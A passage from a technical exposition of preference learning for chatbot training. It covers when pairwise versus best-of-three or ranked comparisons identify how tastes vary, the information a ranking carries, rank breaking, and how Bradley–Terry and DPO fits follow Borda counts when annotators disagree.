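$$\sigma(\beta v) = \frac12 + \frac{\beta v}{4} - \frac{(\beta v)^3}{48} + \dots \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{e^{\beta v} + 1 + e^{-\beta v}} = \frac13 - \frac{(\beta v)^2}{9} + \dots$$

The pairwise share contains only odd powers of $\beta$. Averaging it over readers gives the averages of $\beta$, $\beta^3$ and so on, which are all zero if opposite tastes are equally common. Best-of-three shares give the averages of the even powers, beginning with $\beta^2$, which measures how strong tastes are regardless of direction.

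The theorem's conditions are demanding. The distribution of tastes must have moments (averages of powers) that grow slowly enough to determine it, as normal, uniform and exponential distributions do. The features must vary continuously in every direction, including among nearly identical answers. People's tastes must be unrelated to the questions they see. Random assignment ensures this, but the condition probably fails when users of a public chatbot write their own prompts. Utility must also be a weighted sum of known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general forms of utility as an open question.

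Their paper, subtitled "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", claims in its abstract that binary comparisons are insufficient when each user supplies a finite amount of data, but the proof covers only one comparison per user. With two linked comparisons, say $A$ against $B$ and $B$ against $C$, 39% of readers in the $\pm 2$ population pick the more heavily rhymed poem both times, compared with 25% of indifferent readers. More generally, multiplying the series for two answers from the same person produces the missing even powers, so under similar conditions two varied, linked comparisons per person also identify the distribution of tastes.

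Chidambaram and colleagues consider linked pairs, but for the harder task of learning each person's $\beta$ separately. That requires at least as many different comparisons per person as there are features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features. Learning how tastes vary across a population requires far fewer answers from each person.

Even unlinked pairs can reveal the mix of preferences if people agree about something, because opposite tastes then don't cancel completely. Suppose all readers value money equally and the developer attaches a bonus worth one point of utility to the more heavily rhymed poem. Readers who are indifferent to rhyme then choose that poem 73% of the time, while the $\pm 2$ population chooses it 61% of the time.

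### Correlated utilities

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reach a similar result for a model that doesn't need features. In their correlated probit model, the utilities of all the options follow a joint normal distribution. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average utility of $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Each pair reveals one ratio. An analyst can change the averages slightly and adjust the standard deviations to keep every ratio the same, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that infinitely many models fit any set of pairwise shares.

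The clearest case is one in which all the averages are equal. Every pair is then a tie, whatever the correlations. Let the three utilities have equal variance, with $B$ independent of $A$ and $C$:

| Correlation between $A$ and $C$ | Every pair | Share choosing $B$ from all three |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 50–50 | 27% |
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50–50 | 43% |
| 1 | 50–50 | 50% |

The last row is the bus example, with $B$ as the blue bus.

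To prove that triples identify the model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first take the ratios from the pairs. With the ratios fixed, the three-way shares rise or fall steadily with the correlation between two utility differences, such as $A - B$ and $B - C$, so each share corresponds to exactly one correlation. Because $A - B$ and $B - C$ add up to $A - C$, the standard deviations of the three differences can be treated as the sides of a triangle whose angles are given by the correlations. The angles fix the triangle's shape but not its size, which corresponds to the unit of utility and can't be recovered from choices. If two triples share a pair, their triangles share a side, so the analyst can scale the triangles to match and join all the options into one model.

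The proof uses the pairwise shares as well as best-of-three data, although the abstract describes best-of-three data as sufficient. With just three options, the pairwise shares are necessary because a best-of-three question gives only two numbers and the model has four unknowns.

For $n$ options and an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each parameter, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give a method that needs a number of three-way rankings roughly proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove that no method can improve much on that rate. The method doesn't have to cover all the triples, whose number grows as $n^3$. But the guarantee also includes a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how often each ordering of any three options occurs. Since three options have six orderings, $\gamma$ is at most 1/6, and the factor is at least $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. The result therefore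 shows how the number of rankings needed grows with the number of options, but it doesn't give a usable sample size.

In the experiments, a fitted model predicted a person's choice between two options from her ranking of four others. The first experiments used artificial data from known probit models. The logit in the table is the standard one, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

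| Average utilities | Covariances | Logit | Probit fitted to pairs | Probit fitted to best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | ±1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| All equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different | ±1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Different | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

Pairs fail completely in the first two rows, as the theory predicts, but do well in the last two. Counting the unknowns explains much of this difference. With eight options, the probit model has 34 unknowns and the pairs supply 28 numbers. If the averages differ, the pairs therefore leave only six degrees of freedom. If the averages are equal, all 28 numbers are 50% and carry no information about correlations. The proof that pairs are insufficient holds in both cases, but the amount of information lost in practice can range from slight to total.

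The real data covered sushi, jokes and films. Fitting correlations from pairs gave lower median accuracy in all 16 tests than the logit, which ignores correlations. The best-of-three probit did better, but it matched the logit to the nearest percentage point in 14 tests, was two points more accurate in one and was one point less accurate in the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest gains to large differences in average popularity, which predict most choices without correlations. The researchers derived the three-way answers from existing ratings and rankings, so the tests don't show how people choose when they are given three options.

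Correlations mattered more in choosing a menu. When the models were used to find the two kinds of sushi that would serve diners best, the logit gave fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to similar people. The best-of-three probit gave sea urchin in place of one of the tunas. Sea urchin is divisive, but people who dislike tuna tend to enjoy it. Menus of two or three items chosen with the probit included more people's favourites than those chosen with the logit.

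### Why three options suffice in some models

These theorems don't contradict Fishburn's example. With four options, a mix of rankings has 23 free shares, while the correlated probit model has only eight unknowns. Choices from pairs and triples supply 14 numbers. Many mixes of rankings may fit those numbers, and assuming normal utilities selects one of them.

A probit model can come very close to both of Fishburn's populations. Let $z$ be a normally distributed taste with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose options 1 and 2 have utilities $10 + z$ and $10 - z$, and options 3 and 4 have utilities $z$ and $-z$. People with positive $z$ rank the options 1234, and people with negative $z$ rank them 2143, apart from a tiny number with extreme tastes. Reversing the signs for options 3 and 4 produces the other population.

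Under the normality assumption, choices from menus distinguish the two models through events such as someone choosing 3 over 1. This never happens in one population and happens about three times in ten million choices in the other. An analyst who relied on this difference would be assuming that the normal curve is accurate in its far tail. Asking a few people about both pairs, 1 against 2 and 3 against 4, would clearly distinguish the models without any assumption about tails.

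### Groups with their own utilities

An analyst can divide the population into a few groups instead of assuming a continuous spread of tastes. A mixture of Plackett–Luce models gives each group a share of the population and its own utilities. The probability of a ranking is the average of the groups' Plackett–Luce probabilities, weighted by their shares. The population as a whole usually violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though each group satisfies it.

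Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, study such mixtures when people rank all the options or only their top few. No mixture model with two or more groups is identified for every possible set of utilities. If two groups have the same utilities, for example, nobody can tell how large each group is. But Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the features, two-group mixtures are generically identified, meaning they are identified for all but a negligible set of parameter values.

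The limit on the number of groups is an important part of the assumption. With four options and two groups, a mixture without features has seven unknowns but only six pairwise shares to determine them. With enough groups, each having widely spaced utilities, a mixture can approximate any mix of rankings, so Fishburn's ambiguity applies again.

Zhao and colleagues also give an example in which a good fit isn't enough to explain people's choices. A carmaker estimates how buyers' incomes affect their preferences, using two buyers and two cars that differ in both price and fuel economy. One set of parameters implies that richer buyers are more averse to high prices, and another implies that they are more drawn to high prices, yet both sets give exactly the same choice probabilities for these buyers and cars. The carmaker could use either set to predict these choices, but it might draw the wrong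 conclusion about the reasons for them.

Chidambaram and colleagues bring groups into chatbot training with a method they call EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of annotator, and alternates between two steps. In the first, it estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{answer } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{answer } j \text{ of annotator } i)}$$

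Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the population, and $P_k$ is the probability that copy $k$ assigns to an answer. In the other step, it updates the shares and trains each copy with DPO, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its type. (A further algorithm combines the copies into a single chatbot.)

Linking each annotator's answers matters because their probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and the model for the first type gives each of an annotator's answers a probability of 73%, while the model for the second gives it 27%. After one answer, the annotator has a 73% chance of belonging to the first type. After three, the chance is 95%.

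Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator answered one question, choosing from either two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately the best-matching copy predicted each personality's preferences.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
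| EM-DPO with pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO with best-of-three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate chatbots, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Best-of-three answers improved the results for the opposed personalities, but they were still far below those of chatbots trained on plenty of data with the true types. Some of the gain may also come from each best-of-three answer containing more information than a pairwise answer, since the comparison used the same number of each.

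Another test used answers from national opinion polls to simulate annotators from four countries. Each annotator answered 32 pairwise questions, which gave the method plenty of linked answers. Compared with a single chatbot, EM-DPO raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but lowered it from 73.2% to 71.5% for Indonesia and from 75.4% to 74.7% for Mexico. Training a separate chatbot on each country's data gave only 70.3% for Britain and 73.8% for Mexico, so knowing where an annotator came from could improve accuracy little in this test.

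## How much information a comparison or a ranking carries

Unlinked pairs can't distinguish opposed readers from evenly mixed ones, however many people answer, but best-of-three choices can. That comparison assumes unlimited data, and a developer with a limited budget also needs to know how quickly each kind of answer brings an estimate close to the truth. Under the Plackett–Luce model, for instance, pairs and complete rankings both identify the utilities, so the choice between them depends on speed and cost. We assume for now that Plackett–Luce is true.

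### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. The maximum is therefore 1 bit for a choice between two options, 1.58 bits for a choice of the best of three, and 4.58 bits for a ranking of four, which has 24 possible orders.

Counting bits gives a lower limit on the number of comparisons that sorting requires. Suppose a reader who never contradicts herself wants to put 100 poems in order. Identifying one of the 100! possible orders takes 525 bits, so no method can guarantee the right order with fewer than 525 comparisons. For $n$ options the limit is $\log_2 n!$, which grows roughly as $n \log_2 n$. Merge sort, a standard method that combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 573 comparisons for the 100 poems. There are 4,950 pairs, but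 merge sort can skip most of them because it uses earlier answers to choose the next pair. An analyst who had to fix the list of pairs in advance would need all 4,950, since only a direct comparison can settle the order of two poems that are neighbours in the ranking.

Real answers are noisy, which makes them much less informative. Suppose we know that the better of two poems wins 73% of the time, but we don't know which poem is better. With $p = 0.73$, one answer removes

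$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) = 0.16$$

bits of our uncertainty. If the better poem wins 60% of the time, the figure falls to 0.03. The answer is still hard to predict, but most of what it reveals is the reader's mood at that moment.

Close pairs therefore take many answers to put in order. With a utility gap of 1, the majority of 11 independent answers is right 95% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, the same reliability takes about 1,080 answers. Ge and colleagues prove that when utilities are weighted sums of features and the noise is smooth, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, no method can efficiently learn to predict preferences from every possible source of pairs, because a source might supply only near-ties.

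### What a ranking is worth in pairs

Bits measure how much an answer narrows down a list of possibilities. For a numerical quantity such as a utility gap, statisticians use Fisher information, which measures how precisely they can estimate the quantity from the data. If each of $N$ independent answers has Fisher information $I$, the standard error of a good estimate is about $1/\sqrt{NI}$.

Under Bradley–Terry, one comparison has Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the gap in utility between two options, where $p$ is the probability that the first is chosen. The information is highest at an even split, where it equals 1/4, so 100 answers give a standard error of 0.2. When $p$ is 99%, it falls to 0.0099, and 100 answers give a standard error of about 1.

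Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, so we can start with one choice from $m$ options of equal utility. The derivative of the log-probability of the choice with respect to $u_i$ is $1 - 1/m$ if the person picks option $i$, and $-1/m$ if she picks another. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information about $u_i$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Summing this over the $m$ options gives $(m-1)/m$, which is 1/2 for a pair. A choice from $m$ options therefore carries as much information as $2(m-1)/m$ pairwise comparisons. This is 1.33 comparisons for a choice from three options and just under two for a choice from a hundred.

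A ranking of $K$ options contains a choice from $K$, then a choice from $K-1$, and so on down to the last two. Once we know the earlier choices, each later one is a fresh draw, so the information adds up. The whole ranking is worth

$$2\sum_{m=2}^{K} \frac{m-1}{m}$$

independent pairs, spread evenly over the same options. The same sum appears in a lower limit on estimation error that Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derive for any unbiased method.

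| Options ranked | Maximum bits | Pairs implied by the ranking | Worth in independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 4.58 | 6 | 3.83 |
| 9 | 18.5 | 36 | 12.3 |

The last two columns differ because the implied pairs overlap. If a reader ranks $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$, her preference for $A$ over $C$ follows. A temporary increase in how much she likes $A$ also moves it above all its rivals at once.

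If the randomness comes from lasting differences between readers, judgments of pairs are independent only when different people make them. One reader's ranking of nine poems then carries about as much information as 12 readers judging one pair each.

Simulations by Hajek and colleagues agree with the formula. The researchers generated complete rankings of 1,024 items and split each one into rankings of smaller and smaller separate sets, ending with 512 pairs. With plenty of data and equal utilities, the squared error was about four times as large for the pairs as for the complete rankings. The formula predicts this ratio, since it equates a ranking of 1,024 items with about 2,033 pairs, or about four times as many as the 512 used.

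When the utilities were spread between −2 and 2, the error rose about sixfold. A random pair from that range is often lopsided, and its Fisher information averages 0.166 instead of 0.25. That difference is enough to account for the increase from fourfold to sixfold.

### How many answers a set of scores needs

Hajek and colleagues also prove bounds on how much data is needed to estimate the utilities of $n$ options. The amount of data here is the total number of times options appear in people's rankings, so a pair counts as two and a ranking of four counts as four. A total at least proportional to $n$ is necessary for any method, and a total proportional to $n \log n$ is enough if options are assigned to people at random.

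The logarithm appears here because choosing pairs at random leaves some options out, which is a different reason than in sorting. After 3,500 random pairs among 1,000 options, we should still expect about one option that nobody has judged.

Estimating utilities precisely takes many more comparisons than covering every option. Estimating each of 1,000 similar utilities with a standard error of 0.2 requires each option to appear in about 100 comparisons, or 50,000 pairs in total. About 13,000 rankings of four options would give the same precision. Sorting 1,000 options would take only about 8,500 comparisons if the answers had no noise.

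An uneven spread of comparisons is risky when a system picks the option with the highest score, because an option that few people have judged can score high by luck. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case with four possible actions and proves that picking the action with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, whatever the number of comparisons. Judging each action by the low end of its plausible range instead gives a loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

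### Splitting rankings into pairs

Analysts often use rank breaking, which means converting rankings into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry as though people had judged each pair separately. This lets them use fast methods designed for pairs, and the exact calculation is too slow to be practical for some kinds of partial ranking.

Utilities can be estimated by splitting a complete ranking into all of its pairs, with little loss of precision. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that the estimates converge to the true utilities if the comparisons connect all the options. By their variance formula, when all options have equal utility, a split ranking of three options carries as much information as 2.25 separate pairwise comparisons, compared with 2.33 for the exact method. The figures are 3.6 and 3.83 for four options, and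 10.8 and 12.3 for nine.

The margins of error are a bigger problem. A ranking of nine options yields 36 pairs, but only as much evidence as 10.8 independent pairs. If software treats all 36 as independent, the true standard errors are 1.8 times as large as the ones it reports. Han and Xu give a corrected formula, which also takes much less computation than the corresponding formula for the exact method, by a factor of 720 for rankings of eight.

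A simple way to avoid the overlap is to keep only pairs that share no option, such as $A$ against $B$ and $C$ against $D$. These pairs are independent under Plackett–Luce, which is why *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses them. But a ranking of nine options yields only four such pairs, which together carry about a third of the ranking's information.

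Dropping the "redundant" pairs is worse, because it creates a bias that more data won't remove. If an analyst keeps only neighbouring pairs, the ranking $ABC$ contributes $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ but not $A$ over $C$. With utilities of 1, 0 and −1, the true share who prefer $A$ to $C$ is 88%, but among the pairs she keeps it is only 81%. She loses the comparison of $A$ and $C$ whenever $B$ falls between them, which happens in 55% of the rankings that put $A$ above $C$ but only 20% of those that put $C$ above $A$.

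Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, credit Azari Soufiani and colleagues with the general rule for splitting a ranking into pairwise comparisons. If an analyst compares the option in a given place with any option below it, she must compare it with every option below it and weight those comparisons equally. Otherwise the estimates are generally biased.

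Under this rule, we can safely split a reader's choice of the best of three poems into two pairs, each ranking the chosen poem above one of the others. Splitting a choice of the worst of three into pairs biases the estimate. With the same utilities as before, the true share who prefer $A$ to $B$ is 73%, but the pairs from worst-of-three answers put it at 82%. This happens because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top down, so first and last places follow different formulas.

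For partial rankings in general, Khetan and Oh look for options whose exact position is known. If a person puts $a$ first, then $b$, $c$ and $d$ in no particular order, then $e$ and finally $f$, the analyst can safely use the comparisons of $a$ with everything below it and of $e$ with $f$, but has to discard the fact that $b$ ranks above $e$.

They also recommend dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of options below the higher-placed one. For a complete ranking of nine with equal utilities, the split ranking then carries as much information as 11.9 pairs, up from 10.8. In their simulations of people listing their favourites from sets of 128 items, the weighted version was as accurate as the exact method. Randomly chosen pairs with equal weights produced an error that more data couldn't remove, although they were sometimes more accurate with small samples.

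### When Plackett–Luce is false

The exact method is more precise because it assumes the model is correct, so it can mislead when the model is wrong. In the opposed population, half $ABC$ and half $CBA$, each option wins half of its comparisons with any other. Splitting the complete rankings into all their pairs preserves these shares, as it would for any population. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the complete rankings instead gives $B$ a utility 0.35 higher than the others, so the model predicts that $B$ beats $A$ 59% of the time.

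Splitting best-of-three answers into pairwise comparisons causes a much larger error here. Since nobody names $B$ as the best, it loses every comparison in the resulting data instead of winning half of them. The rule for when answers can be split safely depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which this population violates.

Both methods can be used in RLHF when annotators rank several answers to a prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* provides guarantees for each and shows that the exact method is more precise in large samples. The exact method's guarantee looks worse because its error bound grows with $K$, but the paper attributes this to a loose proof. The split version loses little precision and preserves the pairwise shares, so it seems the more cautious choice for a developer who doubts the Plackett–Luce model.

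### Time, attention and the lower ranks

A ranking of four poems saves time if it takes less than 3.83 times as long as judging one pair. The saving probably comes from reading fewer poems, not from making fewer comparisons. If all orders are equally likely, a person who sorts nine poems by comparing them two at a time needs at least 18.5 comparisons on average, and her ranking carries only as much information as 12.3 separate pairs. But she reads only nine poems, whereas judging 12.3 separate pairs involves reading about 25. Rankings should therefore save the most time for texts that take long to read and little time to compare.

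People can keep only a limited number of options in mind. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* restricts its analysis to small $K$ for this reason and cites advice to ask people about no more than seven options. Khetan and Oh mention evidence that crowd workers are more efficient at comparing items in batches than at ranking them all or picking the top one.

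The formula for a ranking's worth assumes that people choose the eighth place as carefully as the first. A ranking of nine options is worth 12.3 pairwise comparisons, and the first three places account for 5.2 of them. Asking only for the top three is therefore a reasonable compromise. A top-three ranking still implies the order of 21 pairs, by a counting rule in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019).

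If people stop paying attention after the first few places, the remaining places add little information and distort the estimates. Suppose readers choose their favourite of $A$, $B$ and $C$ carefully but order the other two at random. With utilities of 1, 0 and −1, only 58% of their rankings would put $B$ above $C$, compared with 73% if they ranked all three carefully. An analyst can look for this by fitting a Plackett–Luce model separately to the higher and lower places. If the model holds, both fits should give the same utility gaps, so smaller gaps in the lower places suggest that people were paying less attention.

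Best–worst scaling also reduces the effort, because the person sees a short list and names only the best and worst options. With four options there are 12 possible answers, or 3.58 bits, and each answer gives the order of five of the six pairs. Under Plackett–Luce with equal utilities, the answer carries about as much information as 3.6 pairwise comparisons, nearly as much as the complete ranking.

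That figure depends on the shape of the noise. Under Plackett–Luce, a worst-of-four choice carries about twice as much information as a best-of-four choice, because the Gumbel distribution has a short left tail and an option seldom comes last through bad luck. If people instead pick the best by Luce's rule and then the worst of the remaining three by its mirror image, the two choices carry as much information as 1.5 and 1.33 pairwise comparisons, or 2.8 in total. Best–worst scaling provides more information than a single comparison in either case, but how much more depends on how people decide what they like least.

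### Choosing the next pair

Rankings have an advantage partly because a long list contains close rivals for every option. An analyst who picks pairs one at a time can get the same benefit by matching each option with others of similar estimated utility. In Hajek and colleagues' second simulation, this would reduce the disadvantage of pairs from about six back to about four. For reward models, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* suggests a related strategy of comparing answers that differ in ways the earlier pairs covered poorly.

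The savings are larger when the analyst doesn't need to estimate every utility. Suppose she wants to find the best of ten poems. One has a utility of 3, the next best has 2.5 and the other eight have 0. If she spreads her comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs, she needs about 1,070 of them to be 95% sure which of the top two is better. If she instead rules out the other eight first, which takes a few dozen comparisons, she then needs only about 46 between the top two.

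Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how best to concentrate comparisons to find the top $k$ of $n$ options. The analyst sets an acceptable probability of error, $\delta$, and the method chooses pairs to compare until it can identify the top $k$ with at most that probability of error. The paper also describes an earlier elimination method by Ren and colleagues (2020), which picks an option close to the $k$-th best and compares the others with it. It accepts those that are clearly better, drops those that are clearly worse, and repeats the process with the rest.

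Goldberger and Rudi's own method starts from the $k(n-k)$ pairs that have one option inside the true top $k$ and one outside. Any wrong choice of the top $k$ must reverse at least one of these boundary pairs. The method then sets up a game in which one player divides the comparisons among all the pairs, and the other looks for the boundary pair whose order the data leaves most in doubt. The first player's best strategy is the ideal way to divide the comparisons.

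The ideal division depends on the unknown utilities, so the method estimates them as it goes and adjusts its choice of pairs. Goldberger and Rudi prove that the expected number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum as $\delta$ gets smaller. With only two options, the minimum follows from the bits above. If the better option wins 73% of the time, each answer provides 0.16 bits about which is better. An error rate of one in a thousand requires about 10 bits, or about 62 comparisons.

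These guarantees assume that everyone shares one utility scale and that the analyst knows the link function. If readers disagree, a search for close contests will also find pairs on which they are firmly divided, and may use many of its comparisons on them. More comparisons won't produce a winner when readers are evenly split, so the search could continue indefinitely. If Bradley–Terry is false, the fitted scores match the most-compared pairs best, as Pukdee and colleagues found, so an analyst who concentrates on the boundary gets scores that fit well there and possibly badly elsewhere. That does little harm if she only wants the top $k$, but it matters if someone later uses the same scores to train a chatbot.

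## What one utility scale represents when people disagree

People who disagree don't share a utility scale, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their pooled answers still gives each option a single score. Suppose 60% of readers value poem $A$ 1 unit of utility more than poem $B$, and the other 40% value $B$ 10 units more than $A$. If each reader always picks the poem they value more, $A$ wins 60% of the comparisons and the model scores it 0.41 higher than $B$, even though $B$'s average utility is 3.4 units higher.

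The result would change if everyone's answers contained logistic noise of width 1. $A$'s supporters would then choose it only 73% of the time, while $B$'s supporters would almost never choose $A$, so poem $A$ would win just 44% of the comparisons. Noise gives strong preferences some extra influence because people contradict themselves less when they care more. But this effect soon levels off. Someone who gains 10 units from $B$ already chooses it more than 99.99% of the time, so a gain of 100 would make no visible difference.

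In a higher-stakes example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college, and asks its users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to students who need the grant to afford college. The paper calls family income "hidden context" because it affects people's answers but isn't one of the reward model's inputs. The term also covers an annotator's mood and the instructions she was following.

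### Average win rates

With more than two options, a single fit doesn't always follow the majority either. The table gives the utilities of three groups of readers for three poems.

| Share of readers | Utility of $A$ | Utility of $B$ | Utility of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If readers never waver, $A$ beats each of the other poems 55% of the time, and $B$ beats $C$ 80% of the time. A poem's Borda count is its average win rate against the others, which is 55% for $A$, 62.5% for $B$ and 32.5% for $C$. A Bradley–Terry fit puts $B$ first, 0.21 ahead of $A$, and predicts that 55% of readers prefer $B$ to $A$, although 55% actually prefer $A$ to $B$.

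Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens. If developers sample all pairs equally often and give each option its own free score, the fitted scores put the options in the order of their Borda counts. (Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also credit a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues with the link.) The proof uses the fact that at the best fit, a small change in any score leaves the loss unchanged. Write $r_i$ for the score of option $i$ and $p(i,j)$ for the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$. With the logistic curve, the condition for each option is

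$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p(i,j)$$

so the model predicts the right total number of wins for every option, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. Now add one half to each side, as if each option also tied with itself. The left side becomes $F(r_i)$, where

$$F(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$$

is the same increasing function for every option. An option with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

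Uneven sampling changes the total that the fit has to match. If developers draw both members of each pair independently from a pool of answers, a win against a common answer counts for more than a win against a rare one. In the example above, poem $B$ comes first because it does so well against $C$. If $C$ makes up less than a sixth of the pool, $A$ comes first instead, even though readers' preferences are the same. If developers choose pairs in some other way, each option may be compared with a different mix of options. In that case there is no single function $F$, and the order may not match any Borda count.

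*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same property. In one constructed case, raising one answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The researchers also looked for the effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating each question's possible answers as the options. Changing the pool could alter the Borda order in 306 questions and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the order. The researchers inferred each political group's utilities from how many of its members gave each answer, so the test shows that realistic divisions of opinion can produce the effect, but not how often it happens with chatbot answers.

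Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches average utility when people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option, except under some unusual distributions. The grant example does not meet this condition because students differ far more about the grant than about most other advice.

Borda counts can also favour an answer that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have higher average utility than medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count by a tiny margin. A medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. At $\beta = 1$, a chatbot that started out writing all three lengths equally often would therefore end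 up writing medium ones 33.6% of the time, while the best chatbot by average utility would write them 26% of the time.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, the network returns an average $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$, and predicts

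$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

The other version spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. In both versions, a divisive response stands out because its win rates are unusually close to even. For example, if a poem has an average score of 0 and its two rivals have averages of 1 and −1, all with a standard deviation of 1, the poem beats the better rival 24% of the time and the worse one 76% of the time. If the poem's standard deviation is 3 instead, it beats them 38% and 62% of the time.

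The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses and attributed the rest to hidden context. With the first version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. With the other version, it was 63%, 53% and 41%. The share was lowest for the combined data in both versions, so both detected the mix of criteria without being given that information. But the two versions produced very different shares for the same data, so the measure is better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much hidden context one contains.

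The spread can also help against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of such prompts. When the researchers ranked answers by the first percentile of the score distribution, the second version of their method preferred the harmful answer for 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% instead of 68%. A harmful answer often does well on one criterion and badly on the other, so its scores spread widely and its first percentile is low. The same rule could also lower the ranking of the grant information, since students disagree about that too.

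The method treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it can't represent readers who love one poem and therefore dislike another. In the opposed population, where half the people rank the options $ABC$ and half rank them $CBA$, every comparison splits evenly. Equal averages fit those splits whatever the spreads are, so the method can't detect the division. The spread also combines momentary wavering with lasting disagreement.

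### Why average utility stays hidden

Go back to the table of three groups and change two numbers. Let $A$ be worth 5 to its supporters instead of 2, and let $C$ be worth 2 to its supporters instead of 10. Every reader ranks the poems as before, so every comparison comes out the same way. Yet the poem with the highest average utility is now $A$, at 2.75, whereas before it was $C$, at 2.25. (The majorities now agree with average utility about every pair, and the Bradley–Terry fit still puts $B$ first.)

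Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from unlinked, noiseless comparisons, however many there are. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous link function, including Bradley–Terry. The earlier example, in which two populations both split evenly but have average utility gaps of opposite sign, is one such case.

Recording who gave each answer wouldn't help with the table, because those readers' answers don't depend on how strongly they feel. It helps when people waver less about what matters more to them. Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to improve DPO. Let $\bar d$ be the average utility gap between two responses and $V$ the variance of that gap across people. Then

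$$P(A \text{ over } B) \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Pairs of answers from the same annotators are enough to estimate $V$ and put the term back. The result is still an approximation, since two populations can have the same $V$ and different average gaps.

An exact method needs an answer from every type of person on every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a person chooses $A$ are $e^{d}$, where $d$ is her own utility gap. Multiplying the odds for $K$ types gives

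$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = e^{d_1 + \dots + d_K} = e^{K \bar d}$$

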